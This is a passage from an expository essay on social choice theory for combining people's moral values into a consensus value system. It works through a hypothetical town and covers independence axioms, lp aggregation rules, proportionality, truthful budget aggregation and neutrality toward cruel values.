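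If the town always recalculates, list independence implies independence. The town could remove values one at a time until only security and liberty were left without changing the order of those two, so their order must depend only on how people rank them against each other. Independence does not imply list independence, however. A rule could copy Ana's ranking whenever the list has three values and Ben's whenever it has four. It would satisfy independence for each list, but adding a fourth value could reverse the order of the original three.

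List independence is hard to satisfy even if it applies only to the winning value. When Ana, Ben and Chloe's majorities form a cycle, a majority prefers some other value to whichever one the rule puts first. If the town removes the third value and follows the majority, the winner loses, even though the removed value had not won. Holliday and Pacuit prove that no rule that follows the majority when there are just two options can avoid this conflict.

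### The case for ignoring the other values

Independence reduces the information a town needs. To decide between security and liberty, it can ask each resident one question instead of asking for a full ranking.

It also leaves less room for manipulation. If the third row of the table shows everyone's honest rankings, the two residents who prefer liberty can bring it to the top by pretending to care more about privacy than about security. Manipulation is less of a worry if the town infers rankings from behaviour, since people would have to act on the pretence.

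People can also manipulate the result by choosing what goes on the list. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer against Michelle at the age of 12. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Somebody also has to choose which values go on the questionnaire, and there are usually several reasonable lists, so an official who wanted liberty to win could have added privacy.

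*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) proposes a measure of how much a rule's ranking depends on which options are included. One removes each option in turn, reruns the rule and counts the pairs of remaining options that change order. The score is 1 if no pair ever changes order and 0 if every removal reverses the whole ranking. In the second row of the table, removing privacy reverses the order of security and liberty, and removing either of the other values changes nothing, so Borda's rule scores 2/3.

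A town can also give up independence without allowing complete reversals. Holliday and Pacuit propose a condition called Coherent IIA. If everyone's order of two options stays the same, the group may withdraw its verdict about them when new majority cycles involve them or existing ones become stronger, but it may not adopt the opposite verdict. Their preferred rule, Split Cycle, discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the 60-resident example used for the Kemeny rule, it discards the majority of 33 to 27 for security over liberty, so neither value beats the other. If everyone then moves fairness to last place, security beats liberty, whereas the Kemeny rule reverses the order of the two. Split Cycle has the disadvantage that its result may not be a ranking. While the cycle exists, liberty beats fairness and fairness beats security, but liberty does not beat security.

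### What the other rankings reveal

Comparing two options in isolation can hide how much is at stake. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by Pearce in which four of five kindergarten children prefer an option that gives each of them 1,001 toys to one that gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which only the second option would cure. Preferences between these two options show only that four children disagree with one. Peitler and Schlag add options in which one of the other four children dies instead. Those children's preferences about the new options show how little the extra toy matters to them.

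The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker condition for this reason. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) explains that it lets the order of two options also depend on how many others each person places between them. The change between the last two rows of the table would not violate this condition. Two residents who had placed privacy between liberty and security now place nothing between them, which may mean that their preference for liberty has weakened.

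Borda's rule always meets Maskin's condition, because the difference in points between two values is one more than the number of values between them. For three options, Gendler constructs very different rules that also meet it, along with other sensible requirements. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that there is much less choice of rules when there are more options.

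For moral values, however, the number of values ranked between two others is a poor measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. If the town listed five kinds of privacy instead of one, the two residents would seem to prefer liberty to security far more strongly. To learn how strongly people feel, the town can ask for weights instead, and averaging those satisfies independence for weights.

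Peitler and Schlag instead propose rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adding them up. If "worst" and "best" refer to the options on the menu, the rule satisfies Arrow's stated condition. If they refer to all possible options, it satisfies menu independence. In both versions, the condition that the rule gives up still holds for options that nobody considers better or worse than all the rest.

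These results are difficult to apply to values. They require preferences between lotteries, and it is unclear what it would mean to prefer one lottery between security and liberty to another. Peitler and Schlag also show that their axioms do not single out one rule if there are too few options for the size of the group. Ten possible values are already too few for a group of five.

Sen questioned menu independence with another example, a dinner guest who may take an apple if there are two in the basket but leave the last one. Good manners give no similar reason to reorder security and liberty when the list changes. A longer list can still change what people mean by their answers, since someone may think of privacy as part of liberty until it is listed separately. The members' own rankings then change, and no axiom about the aggregation rule can prevent that.

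### Values that interact

A weighted sum counts each value separately, but some people don't think about values this way. A resident may believe that security and liberty are each worth little without the other. She would prefer a proposal that scores 0.5 under both to one that scores 0.9 under one value and 0.1 under the other, whichever value gets the 0.9. No weights can represent this preference. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced proposal always gets a weighted sum of 0.5, while the sums for the two unbalanced proposals add up to 1, so at least one of them gets 0.5 or more.

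*On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024) models such interactions with a non-additive measure and the Choquet integral. A non-additive measure gives a weight to every set of values, not only to single values. All the values together have weight 1, and adding a value to a set never lowers its weight, but the weight of a set doesn't have to equal the sum of its members' weights. With two values, the Choquet integral is

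$$\text{score} = \text{lower judgement} + (\text{higher judgement} - \text{lower judgement}) \times \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the weight that the value with the higher judgement has on its own. Suppose the resident gives security 0.2 on its own, liberty 0.3 on its own and the two together 1:

| Proposal | Under security | Under liberty | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 | 0.50 |
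| Mainly good for liberty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Mainly good for security | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.26 |

If the separate weights add up to more than 1, the values overlap, as tradition and conformity might. In that case, a proposal that does well on one of them already achieves most of what the resident cares about.

With three or more values, interaction can make it impossible to say which of two values matters more. Suppose a resident gives 0.4 to security alone and 0.3 to liberty alone, but 0.5 to security with fairness and 0.8 to liberty with fairness. Security matters more than liberty when each is alone, but less when each is combined with fairness. This can't happen with ordinary weights, because fairness would add the same amount to both. Independence for rankings doesn't apply here, because the resident has no single order of security and liberty to submit.

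The town can still keep some independence by averaging the weights that members give to each set of values, so that a set's collective weight depends only on the members' weights for that set. As with ordinary weights, the consensus then respects unanimous verdicts on actions if members share their judgements. But the information is hard to collect, because ten values form 1,022 sets that need a weight. With ordinary weights, nine are enough, because the tenth follows from the total.

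The Choquet integral also requires comparing judgements across values, so a score of 0.5 under security has to mean as much as 0.5 under liberty. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) warns that such a common scale can't be taken for granted when the criteria differ in kind. Whether people's moral values interact in this way is an empirical question. The 2024 paper illustrates its model with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, but this example isn't evidence of how people think.

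### Splitting and merging values

When the town splits a value into parts, the average weights of the parts sum to the average weight of the original value, but the medians may not sum to the original median. In the vote on the fireworks, tradition, beauty and enjoyment each had a median weight of 0. If the town merges them into a single value called festivity, every resident gives it 1/3, so its median is 1/3 rather than 0.

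Security, thrift and sustainability also have medians of 1/3, which brings the total to 4/3. If the weights must add up to 1, the ℓp rule at $p = 1$ leaves festivity at 1/3, because everyone agrees on its weight, and the other three values share the remaining 2/3. The fireworks then score 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (-0.4) = 0.07, up from -0.4. Whether the town supports the display therefore depends on whether its questionnaire has one line for festivity, which leads to support, or three, which lead to opposition.

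A designer who uses medians should therefore be careful with long lists of values. The more finely the town divides its values, the more of them most residents will give zero weight, and those values drop out of the consensus.

Rankings have no weights to add up, so they need another test for splitting, such as Tideman's independence of clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone affects neither whether a clone wins nor whether any particular other candidate wins. In the second row of the first table, liberty and privacy are clones because all five residents rank privacy directly below liberty. Tideman notes that Borda's rule improves a candidate's relative score whenever every voter ranks another candidate directly below them.

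Under the Kemeny rule, splitting a value in two can lower its rank. For the 60 residents, the rule chose the order liberty, fairness, security (total distance 76) over the order security, liberty, fairness (total distance 80). If the town splits liberty into two values that everyone ranks next to each other and in the same order, every comparison with liberty counts twice. The totals become 127 and 125, so security moves into first place.

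Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, avoids this. It accepts majorities one at a time, starting with the largest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Here it accepts liberty over fairness (42 to 18) and fairness over security (35 to 25), and skips security over liberty, whether or not the town has split liberty. Tideman could prove independence of clones only for profiles without certain ties. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) added a tie-breaking rule that makes the property hold in every case.

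A town might also want to rank broad values first, then the narrower values within each, and get the same result as ranking everything at once. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) studies a requirement of this kind, called composition consistency. It identifies some rules for choosing winners that meet the requirement, but proves that no anonymous rule for producing a full ranking does.

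Independence of clones also covers only near-duplicates. Suppose the town splits security into protection from crime and protection from floods. If even one resident, perhaps someone who lives by the river, ranks flood protection first, liberty second and crime protection third, the two kinds of security are not clones and the axiom does not apply to the split.

### How people weight a divided value

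Averaging adds up correctly only if residents divide their own weights correctly, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives, and varied the total number of attributes from three to six. Objectives specified in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think that detail makes an attribute more noticeable and easier to recall.

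*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation, which is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. Suppose a resident's true weight for security is 0.3, and she moves only halfway from an equal division to her true weights. With three values, she reports about 0.32 for security. If the town splits security into two parts whose true weights for her are 0.15 each, the equal share becomes 0.25, so she reports 0.2 for each part and 0.4 in total. The paper uses this idea to estimate the bias and correct for it.

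Other researchers doubt that the effect is so simple. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue from the data of earlier experiments that averages over large groups tend towards even weights and don't show how individuals behave. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. The proposed explanation is that people's answers mainly reflect the order of the attributes, not the full strength of their preferences, and that rescaling the weights to a fixed total distorts them further.

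The objection about averages matters less for a consensus value system, because the consensus is the group average. If residents on average give too much weight to values that are split into parts, the consensus has the same error. These studies come from decision analysis, so the effect could be larger or smaller for moral values. A town could measure it by randomly assigning half its residents a questionnaire that lists security as one value and the other half a questionnaire that splits it into two parts, then comparing the total weight security receives.

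## What is a fair share of influence for people with minority values?

Anonymity and non-dictatorship guarantee people with minority values very little, since a rule can satisfy both and still ignore 40 per cent of the group. The main proposal for guaranteeing them more is proportionality, which gives each value a share of the weight equal to the share of people who support it. Averaging is proportional, but members can gain influence by exaggerating, and rules that remove this incentive have other drawbacks.

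Suppose ten residents weight only security and liberty. Six of them give security 0.9, and the other four give it 0.1. One proposal is to end identity checks at the town festival, which all ten score +1 under liberty and -0.5 under security. The six oppose it with a score of -0.35 each, and the four support it with 0.85 each. The result depends on the setting of the ℓp rule, which picks the consensus closest to the members:

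| Setting | Security's weight | Gap for each of the six | Gap for each of the four | Sum of the gaps | Score for ending checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 3.20 | -0.35 |
| $p = 2$ | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 3.84 | +0.13 |
| $p = \infty$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.00 | +0.25 |

All three settings are anonymous, meaning that swapping residents' names doesn't change the result, and none has a dictator. But at $p = 1$ the consensus is the majority's own value system, and the four residents in the minority could submit any weights without changing it. Anonymity guarantees only that they would have won if there had been six of them. That gives them little protection if the town uses the same consensus for every later decision.

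At $p = \infty$, by contrast, the number of residents who hold each view doesn't affect the result. Security's weight would still be 0.50 if only one resident gave it 0.1 and the other nine gave it 0.9.

### Is p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ Rawlsian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p$ the "ethical principle" of the aggregation. Following González-Pachón and Romero, they associate $p = 1$ with Jeremy Bentham, because it maximises total welfare, and $p = \infty$ with John Rawls, because it protects the worst-off member. But the rule measures the distance between value systems, and drawing conclusions about welfare from that distance requires a further assumption.

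Choosing $p = 1$ minimises total loss if each member's loss is the sum of the gaps between their numbers and the consensus. If loss instead grows with the square of the gap, $p = 2$ minimises the total. In the example, the squared gaps add up to 2.56 at $p = 1$ and 1.54 at $p = 2$. Every finite $p$ minimises total loss under some measure of loss, so a utilitarian could choose any of them. The choice depends on how much worse it is to be far from the consensus than near it.

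The Rawlsian label is harder to defend. Rawls was concerned with people who have the fewest resources and opportunities, whereas the "worst-off" member at $p = \infty$ is whoever has the largest gap on any single number. That could be a rich, contented resident with one unusual opinion. The "worst-off" member may not even be the person who disagrees most overall, since someone with a gap of 0.3 on each of ten numbers counts as better off than someone with a gap of 0.4 on one number and none on the others.

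Equal distance from the consensus doesn't mean equal satisfaction either. At $p = \infty$ all ten residents are 0.4 away from the consensus, but the town ends identity checks, which pleases four and displeases six. And if value systems are judgements about what is right, a person doesn't necessarily lose welfare when the group rejects their judgement. Treating $p$ as a setting for how much extra influence people get for being further from the consensus, and arguing about its fairness directly, is safer.

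### Two applications

In their 2024 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues tried different settings on two real data sets. The first came from the Dutch energy consultation, held in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in 2020. Participants divided their points among the six policies and explained their choices in writing. The consultation's designers identified five common values in these explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

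An existing method then estimated a ranking of these values for each of 795 participants. It starts with a table of which values are relevant to which policies, then adjusts the table to fit each person's explanations. A value's score is the total points the person gave to the policies it is relevant to. The starting table lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so no other value can score higher before the adjustments. Cost-effectiveness may have done well in the results partly because of that table.

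Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the ranking positions, where 1 is the top, and treated differences of up to 0.05 as ties:

| Setting | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| $p = 2$ | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| $p = 3$ | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| $p = 10$ | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
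| $p = \infty$ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Going from $p = 1$ to $p = \infty$ reduced the largest gap between a participant and the consensus from 3 positions to 2, and raised the average gap by only about 8 per cent. But the consensus at $p = \infty$ ranks all five values equally, so the outliers haven't gained much. For each value, somebody in a group of this size is likely to rank it first and somebody else to rank it last, which makes the midpoint 3.

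The results were more extreme for the second part of the value systems, which records whether a person considers a value relevant to a policy (1) or not (0). At $p = 2$, each number is the share of participants who saw a connection. The highest was 45.2 per cent, for leadership and the policy of having the municipality take charge, followed by 39.6 per cent for self-determination and letting residents organise things themselves. No connection had a majority, so at $p = 1$ the consensus contained only zeros. At $p = \infty$ every number was 0.5. Compared with $p = 1$, this halved the largest gap, from 1 to 0.5, but made the average gap about seven times as large. The consensus at $p = 1$ connects no value to any policy, and the one at $p = \infty$ connects every value equally to all of them, so neither could help the municipality to choose a policy.

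The second data set was the European Values Study. The members were 34 countries, and the values were religiosity and permissiveness. A country's grade for religiosity over permissiveness was the share of its citizens who consider religion important. Lera-Leri and colleagues computed the consensus grade twice, first with equal influence for all countries and then with influence in proportion to population:

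| Setting | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| $p = 2$ | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| $p = 3$ | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| $p = \infty$ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, and religiosity ranks first from $p = 3$ upward. The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), so the other 32 countries had no effect on it.

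Changing $p$ can also reverse the verdict on an action. Lera-Leri and colleagues included countries' judgements of parenthood by homosexual couples. When influence is set by population and the grades are used as weights, a weighted sum gives this action a score of 0.11 at $p = 1$ and -0.03 at $p = 2$. The verdict therefore reverses at a lower $p$ than the order of the two values does.

Averaging has an advantage over the other settings because its result doesn't depend on how citizens are grouped. Each grade is a share of citizens, so the population-weighted average of 0.495 is also the average over all citizens. With countries as members, the consensus is 0.444 at $p = 1$ and 0.580 at $p = \infty$. If citizens were the members, each submitting 1 or 0, it would be 0 at $p = 1$ and 0.5 at $p = \infty$. At these settings, a minority's influence therefore depends partly on where its members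 live. Religious citizens have a strong effect at $p = \infty$ because nearly everybody in one country is religious. The same number of religious people spread evenly across Europe would have less effect.

Neither application tests independence. The European data include only two values, so no third value could affect their order. The Dutch data include five and could show whether removing one reorders the others, but the experiments had different aims.

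### Shares in proportion to supporters

Research on public budgets defines fairness more precisely. Residents each propose how to divide a fixed sum among several uses, and a rule combines their proposals. The shares add up to 1, as moral weights do, so the mathematics is the same.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, call a rule proportional if it passes a simple test. Suppose everyone wants the whole budget to go to a single use, though not all to the same one. Each use must then receive the share of the budget that matches its share of supporters. If four residents give their whole weight to security, three to liberty and three to fairness, the results are as follows, provided that the weights must add up to 1:

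| Value | Supporters | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Liberty | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

At $p = 1$, the largest faction takes everything, even though it is a minority. Freeman and colleagues give an example with 100 voters on one side and 99 on the other, where the extra voter decides the whole budget.

Among the ℓp rules only $p = 2$ is proportional. If $n_1$ members give everything to one value and $n_2$ to another, then for finite $p$ above 1 the two collective weights have the ratio

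$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} = \left(\frac{n_1}{n_2}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

This equals $n_1/n_2$ for every pair of numbers only when the exponent is 1. A smaller $p$ exaggerates the majority's lead, and a larger $p$ shrinks it.

Proportional shares are less obviously fair for moral values than for money. In one of Freeman and colleagues' examples, each family wants the education budget to go to its own neighbourhood school, and a proportional split gives every school something. With values, a weight of 0.4 for liberty doesn't give its supporters 40 per cent of the decisions. If every proposal scored +1 under one value and -1 under the other, a town with weights of 0.6 for security and 0.4 for liberty would side with security every time. The minority gains only on proposals that matter more for liberty than for security, as with the identity checks. That is still more influence than it has at $p = 1$,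 and it is sensible for a minority to have influence on such proposals. Proportional weights also don't depend on a value's content, so a cruel value with 10 per cent support gets 10 per cent of the weight unless the town gives some values special standing.

### Proportionality and honest answers

A well-known weakness of averaging is that it rewards exaggeration. One of the six residents who give security 0.9 could report 1 instead and move the average from 0.58 to 0.59, closer to what she wants. If all six do this, the average rises to 0.64. If the other four respond by reporting 0, it falls to 0.60. Everyone has then exaggerated, so the reports no longer show what residents actually think.

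Freeman and colleagues look for truthful rules, under which no member can bring the result closer to their own weights by misreporting them. They measure closeness by adding up the gaps between the result and the member's weights across all values. The $p = 1$ rule is truthful with suitable tie-breaking, but it isn't proportional.

With two values, one rule is both truthful and proportional. The town takes the ten residents' answers for security, adds eleven fixed answers called phantoms at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and uses the median of all 21 numbers. In the example, the median is 0.6, the same figure that averaging produced once everyone had exaggerated, but here nobody has to exaggerate. A resident who wants more than 0.6 is already above the median, so raising her answer does nothing, and lowering it below 0.6 can only move the result away from what she wants. The rule is proportional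 because, if $k$ of the ten residents report 1 and the rest report 0, the median is exactly $k/10$. Freeman and colleagues use a theorem by Hervé Moulin to show that no other anonymous and continuous rule for two values is both truthful and proportional.

With three or more values, separate medians usually don't add up to 1. Freeman and colleagues solve this by letting the phantoms move. All of them start at zero and rise together until the medians add up to 1, and the rule stays truthful even though members' answers affect where the phantoms stop. In their numerical example, three members submit these weights:

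| | Security | Liberty | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second member | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third member | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Phantoms when they stop | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Median of all seven numbers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of the members | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

This is called the independent markets rule because it gives the same numbers as the prices that would result if each value had its own market and every member had one dollar to spend in each. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) explains that the phantoms stay evenly spaced under this rule but rise one after another under a truthful version of the $p = 1$ rule.

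Despite its name, the rule violates independence for weights. The violation is unavoidable because the averaging theorem allows only weighted averages, and in any average that gives two or more people influence, somebody can gain by exaggerating. A town with at least three values therefore cannot have both independence for weights and truthful reporting unless it accepts a dictator or gives weight to values that nobody supports.

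Another drawback is the loss of Pareto optimality, which here means that no other consensus would be closer to some member and no further from anyone. Freeman and colleagues proved that no proportional rule with moving phantoms is Pareto optimal when there are three or more values. Other kinds of truthful rule might have done better, but *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) still listed their existence as an open question. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues found some in *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), but proved that the known limits on how close a truthful rule can come to a fair division apply to them too. In 2025, Brandt and others proved that no rule can be truthful, proportional and Pareto optimal.

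### How much proportionality costs

The test for proportionality applies only when each member cares about only one value, which few people do. Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, propose a stronger condition called decomposability. Under this condition, each of the $n$ members controls $1/n$ of the total weight and may give it only to values whose final weight is no more than that member wanted. It is unrelated to the property of the same name for graded comparisons.

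For the ten residents, decomposability requires exactly 0.6 for security. Any result between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the six less security and more liberty than they want, so all their shares go to security, and the other four shares go to liberty. The average of 0.58 therefore fails this stronger condition, although averaging passes the simpler test.

Decomposability also conflicts with truthful reporting if the rule satisfies neutrality. Cembrano and colleagues show this with two members and three values. One member wants weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other wants 1/3 for each value. The consensus must be 1/3 for each. If the first member instead reports 5/12, 7/24 and 7/24, the consensus must match her report, which is closer to what she wants than 1/3 for each.

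A member's benefit can be measured by overlap, which is the sum, across all values, of the smaller of the member's weight and the collective weight. In the group of ten, the total overlap is 6.8 at $p = 1$ and 6.2 when security gets 0.6, so proportionality lowers the total by about 9 per cent. In the worst case with $m$ values, the highest possible total is $(\sqrt{m}+1)/2$ times what a proportional rule can guarantee, or about 2.1 times for ten values.

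The loss from proportionality looks larger in these worst cases than it is. In one of them, ten out of 100 members support the same value and each of the other 90 supports a different one. The total overlap is 10 if the shared value gets everything and 1.9 if every value gets its proportional share, but the first option leaves 90 per cent of the members with nothing.

Cembrano and colleagues also introduce two rules that achieve the best possible guarantee. UtilProp is truthful and proportional, and GreedyDecomp is decomposable but not truthful. For moral values, both share a fault with the $p = 1$ rule. In the fireworks vote, where three residents supported the display for different reasons, both give 1/3 each to security, thrift and sustainability and nothing to the values that favour fireworks. The consensus then opposes a display that everyone wants. The independent markets rule gives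 the same weights as averaging here, and its consensus supports the display.

The consensus that opposes the fireworks is nevertheless closer to every resident's weights than the average is, with an overlap of 0.67 compared with 0.56. That would be a good reason to prefer it if the town were setting a budget, but with a value system, closeness in weights can lead the group away from its members' verdicts. A town that cares about action-level unanimity therefore shouldn't insist on Pareto optimality in this sense.

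### What people consider a good compromise

A different way to assess fairness is to ask people. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared two ways of choosing between proposals. The utilitarian sum adds the benefits to each group, and the Nash product multiplies them, which penalises any proposal that leaves one group with very little.

Participants read about three groups of equal size and three health proposals, and chose "the best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and by 101 dollars for each of the other two. Another would cut it by 51 dollars for all three groups. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), while the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life.

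When the two methods favoured different proposals, most people chose the Nash product's. Without charts, they chose it in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. With charts, they chose the Nash product's in between 145 and 165 answers and the sum's in between 24 and 38. They still preferred the Nash product when a chart showed benefits as areas, which should have favoured the sum. They also chose it more often than a rule based only on the worst-off group.

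The charts helped participants understand the scenarios. In scenarios where both methods recommended the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in 56 of 132 answers, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With charts, they chose it in 85 to 100, so the answers given without charts are weak evidence.

Moore and colleagues also tested language models that are now several generations old. When the methods disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But when the methods agreed and benefits were limited to the values 1, 51 and 101, it chose the shared answer more often than chance in only one of four conditions, so its apparent agreement with people may have had some other cause. Smaller models' answers were closer to chance.

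The Nash product depends on the choice of zero point. If every group in the medical example received 100 dollars more under both proposals, the product, too, would be higher for the first proposal. The participants may simply have disliked giving one group almost nothing.

The experiments are weak evidence about how much influence a numerical minority should have, because the main scenarios used groups of equal size. The participants were all US adults, and they compared practical benefits, not moral outlooks. One can still apply the Nash product to value systems by multiplying members' overlaps with the consensus. For the ten residents, this product is highest when security has a weight of 0.62, close to the proportional 0.60. If each member cares about only one value, the result is exactly proportional. If people's intuitions carry over from benefits to values, they therefore give proportionality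 some indirect support.

### Letting members choose the fairness rule

If choosing $p$ is an ethical decision, perhaps the members should make it. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose a method (HCVA) in which each member reports how strongly they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism. HCVA derives a single $p$ from the combined answers and uses it to aggregate everyone's values and judgements.

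This leads to a regress, because combining people's views about fairness already requires a $p$. HCVA computes a result for many values of $p$, starting at 1 and rising in steps of 0.1, until the result hardly changes. It then averages the results and picks the $p$ whose result is closest to that average. As described, this choice seems to depend on how members' answers are distributed, not on how egalitarian they are. If all members gave the same answer, every $p$ would produce the same result, and the procedure would have no basis for choosing one. Trevorrow and Ajmeri accept that the procedure isn't completely unbiased.

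They tested HCVA on the 2016 European Social Survey, with countries as members, two values (tradition and hedonism) and one action, an EU-wide social benefit scheme. HCVA chose $p = 2.5$. Each country then "voted" for the methods in order of how close their results came to its own value system:

| Method | Borda points | First places |
|---|---|---|
| HCVA ($p = 2.5$) | 76 | 10 |
| Transition point ($p = 2.2$) | 70 | 7 |
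| Several settings of $p$ at once | 39 | 1 |
| $p = 1$ | 27 | 4 |
| $p = 10$, standing in for $p = \infty$ | 18 | 1 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues' transition point is the $p$ whose consensus is equally far from the consensuses at the two extremes. It doesn't use members' views about fairness, yet its consensus value system was close to HCVA's here, with the same judgements and a difference of only 0.01 in the published preferences. The median gap between a country and the consensus was 0.114 for HCVA and 0.062 for the transition point. On eight sets of artificial data about members' principles, the transition point did better seven times, and HCVA did better only when members' principles were strongly aligned with their values.

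The survey question used as a proxy for egalitarianism asked whether differences in standards of living should be small in a fair society. Someone can want equal incomes without wanting a consensus halfway between the two most extreme moral outlooks, so using this proxy repeats the confusion between welfare and distance. HCVA also assumes that people answer honestly, but Trevorrow and Ajmeri point out that a member who expects to be in the minority could claim to be an egalitarian to gain influence.

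Even if everyone answers honestly, it is odd to let a group vote on how much its minority should count. If most of the ten residents favoured $p = 1$ and the town adopted it, the four in the minority would lose their influence through a majority decision, which is what they needed protection from. To guarantee them a share, the town has to settle the rule before it knows who is in the minority, or consider several agreements instead of one.

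## Must a rule for combining moral values treat every value alike?

A rule for combining moral values may favour some values over others. Such a rule violates neutrality, the axiom that swapping the values' names changes the result only by the same swap. But a rule that always excludes cruel values will sometimes overrule a unanimous group, and somebody has to decide which values count as cruel.

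Neutrality is easy to accept in an election, because candidates have a claim to compete on equal terms and judging their merits is the voters' job. Fairness and cruelty have no such claim. The people who hold these values have a claim to equal treatment, but anonymity already requires the rule to treat people alike. Neutrality also forbids the rule from favoring fairness over cruelty because of what the two values are.

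### A cruel majority

Suppose ten residents assign weights to security, fairness and cruelty, where cruelty is the view that making offenders suffer is good in itself. A councillor proposes publicly flogging shoplifters. Everyone agrees the proposal scores +1 under cruelty, +0.1 under security and -0.8 under fairness.

| | Cruelty | Security | Fairness | Score for flogging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
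| Seven residents | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.64 |
| Three residents | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | -0.62 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 | +0.26 |

The average favours flogging. If every resident swapped their weights for cruelty and fairness, the averages would be 0.49 for fairness and 0.31 for cruelty. A neutral rule has to treat the two profiles symmetrically, so it can't give fairness more protection against a majority that favours cruelty than it would give cruelty if the majority favoured fairness.

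The other rules discussed so far don't help. At $p = 1$, the ℓp rule returns the seven residents' weights. Majority voting, the method that May's theorem picks out for two values, would also let a majority for cruelty win.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines proposals for AI systems to follow society's combined values. He points out that these values can include "torture puppies every other Saturday" if some member of society holds that view.

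### Neutrality follows from other axioms

Arrow's conditions don't include neutrality, but Amartya Sen and other theorists showed in the 1970s that it follows from axioms that look harmless. These are unrestricted domain, transitivity, independence for rankings, and Pareto indifference, which requires the consensus to rank two values equally if everyone does.

Suppose that one year Ana and Ben rank fairness above security and Chloe does the opposite. The next year Ana and Ben rank cruelty above tradition, and again Chloe does the opposite.

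1. Imagine a third profile with the same pattern, in which every resident also ranks fairness level with cruelty, and security level with tradition. Unrestricted domain allows this.
2. By Pareto indifference, the consensus for the third profile also ranks fairness level with cruelty, and security level with tradition. By transitivity, if it puts fairness above security, it must put cruelty above tradition.
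3. By independence, the consensus orders fairness and security as it did in the first year, and cruelty and tradition as it did in the second. The two years' results must therefore match.

The same conclusion holds for weights, because the two axioms of the averaging theorem also imply neutrality. A town that wants to favour fairness therefore has to give up one of those two axioms as well as neutrality.

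Sen was concerned with social states and people's welfare in them. In that setting, the result is what he called welfarism: once we know how well off everyone is in two states, nothing else can affect how society ranks them. He thought this left out too much. In one of his examples, society could either take food from a well-fed person and give it to a hungry one, or leave the food where it is and let the hungry person, who is a sadist, torture the other. If both changes have the same effects on each person's welfare, a welfarist has to consider them equally good, even though one involves torture.

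This objection is weaker when the inputs are judgements about what is right instead of levels of welfare, because the rule then takes into account residents' condemnation of torture. The problem remains when most residents don't condemn torture, as with the flogging.

### Excluding some values and protecting others

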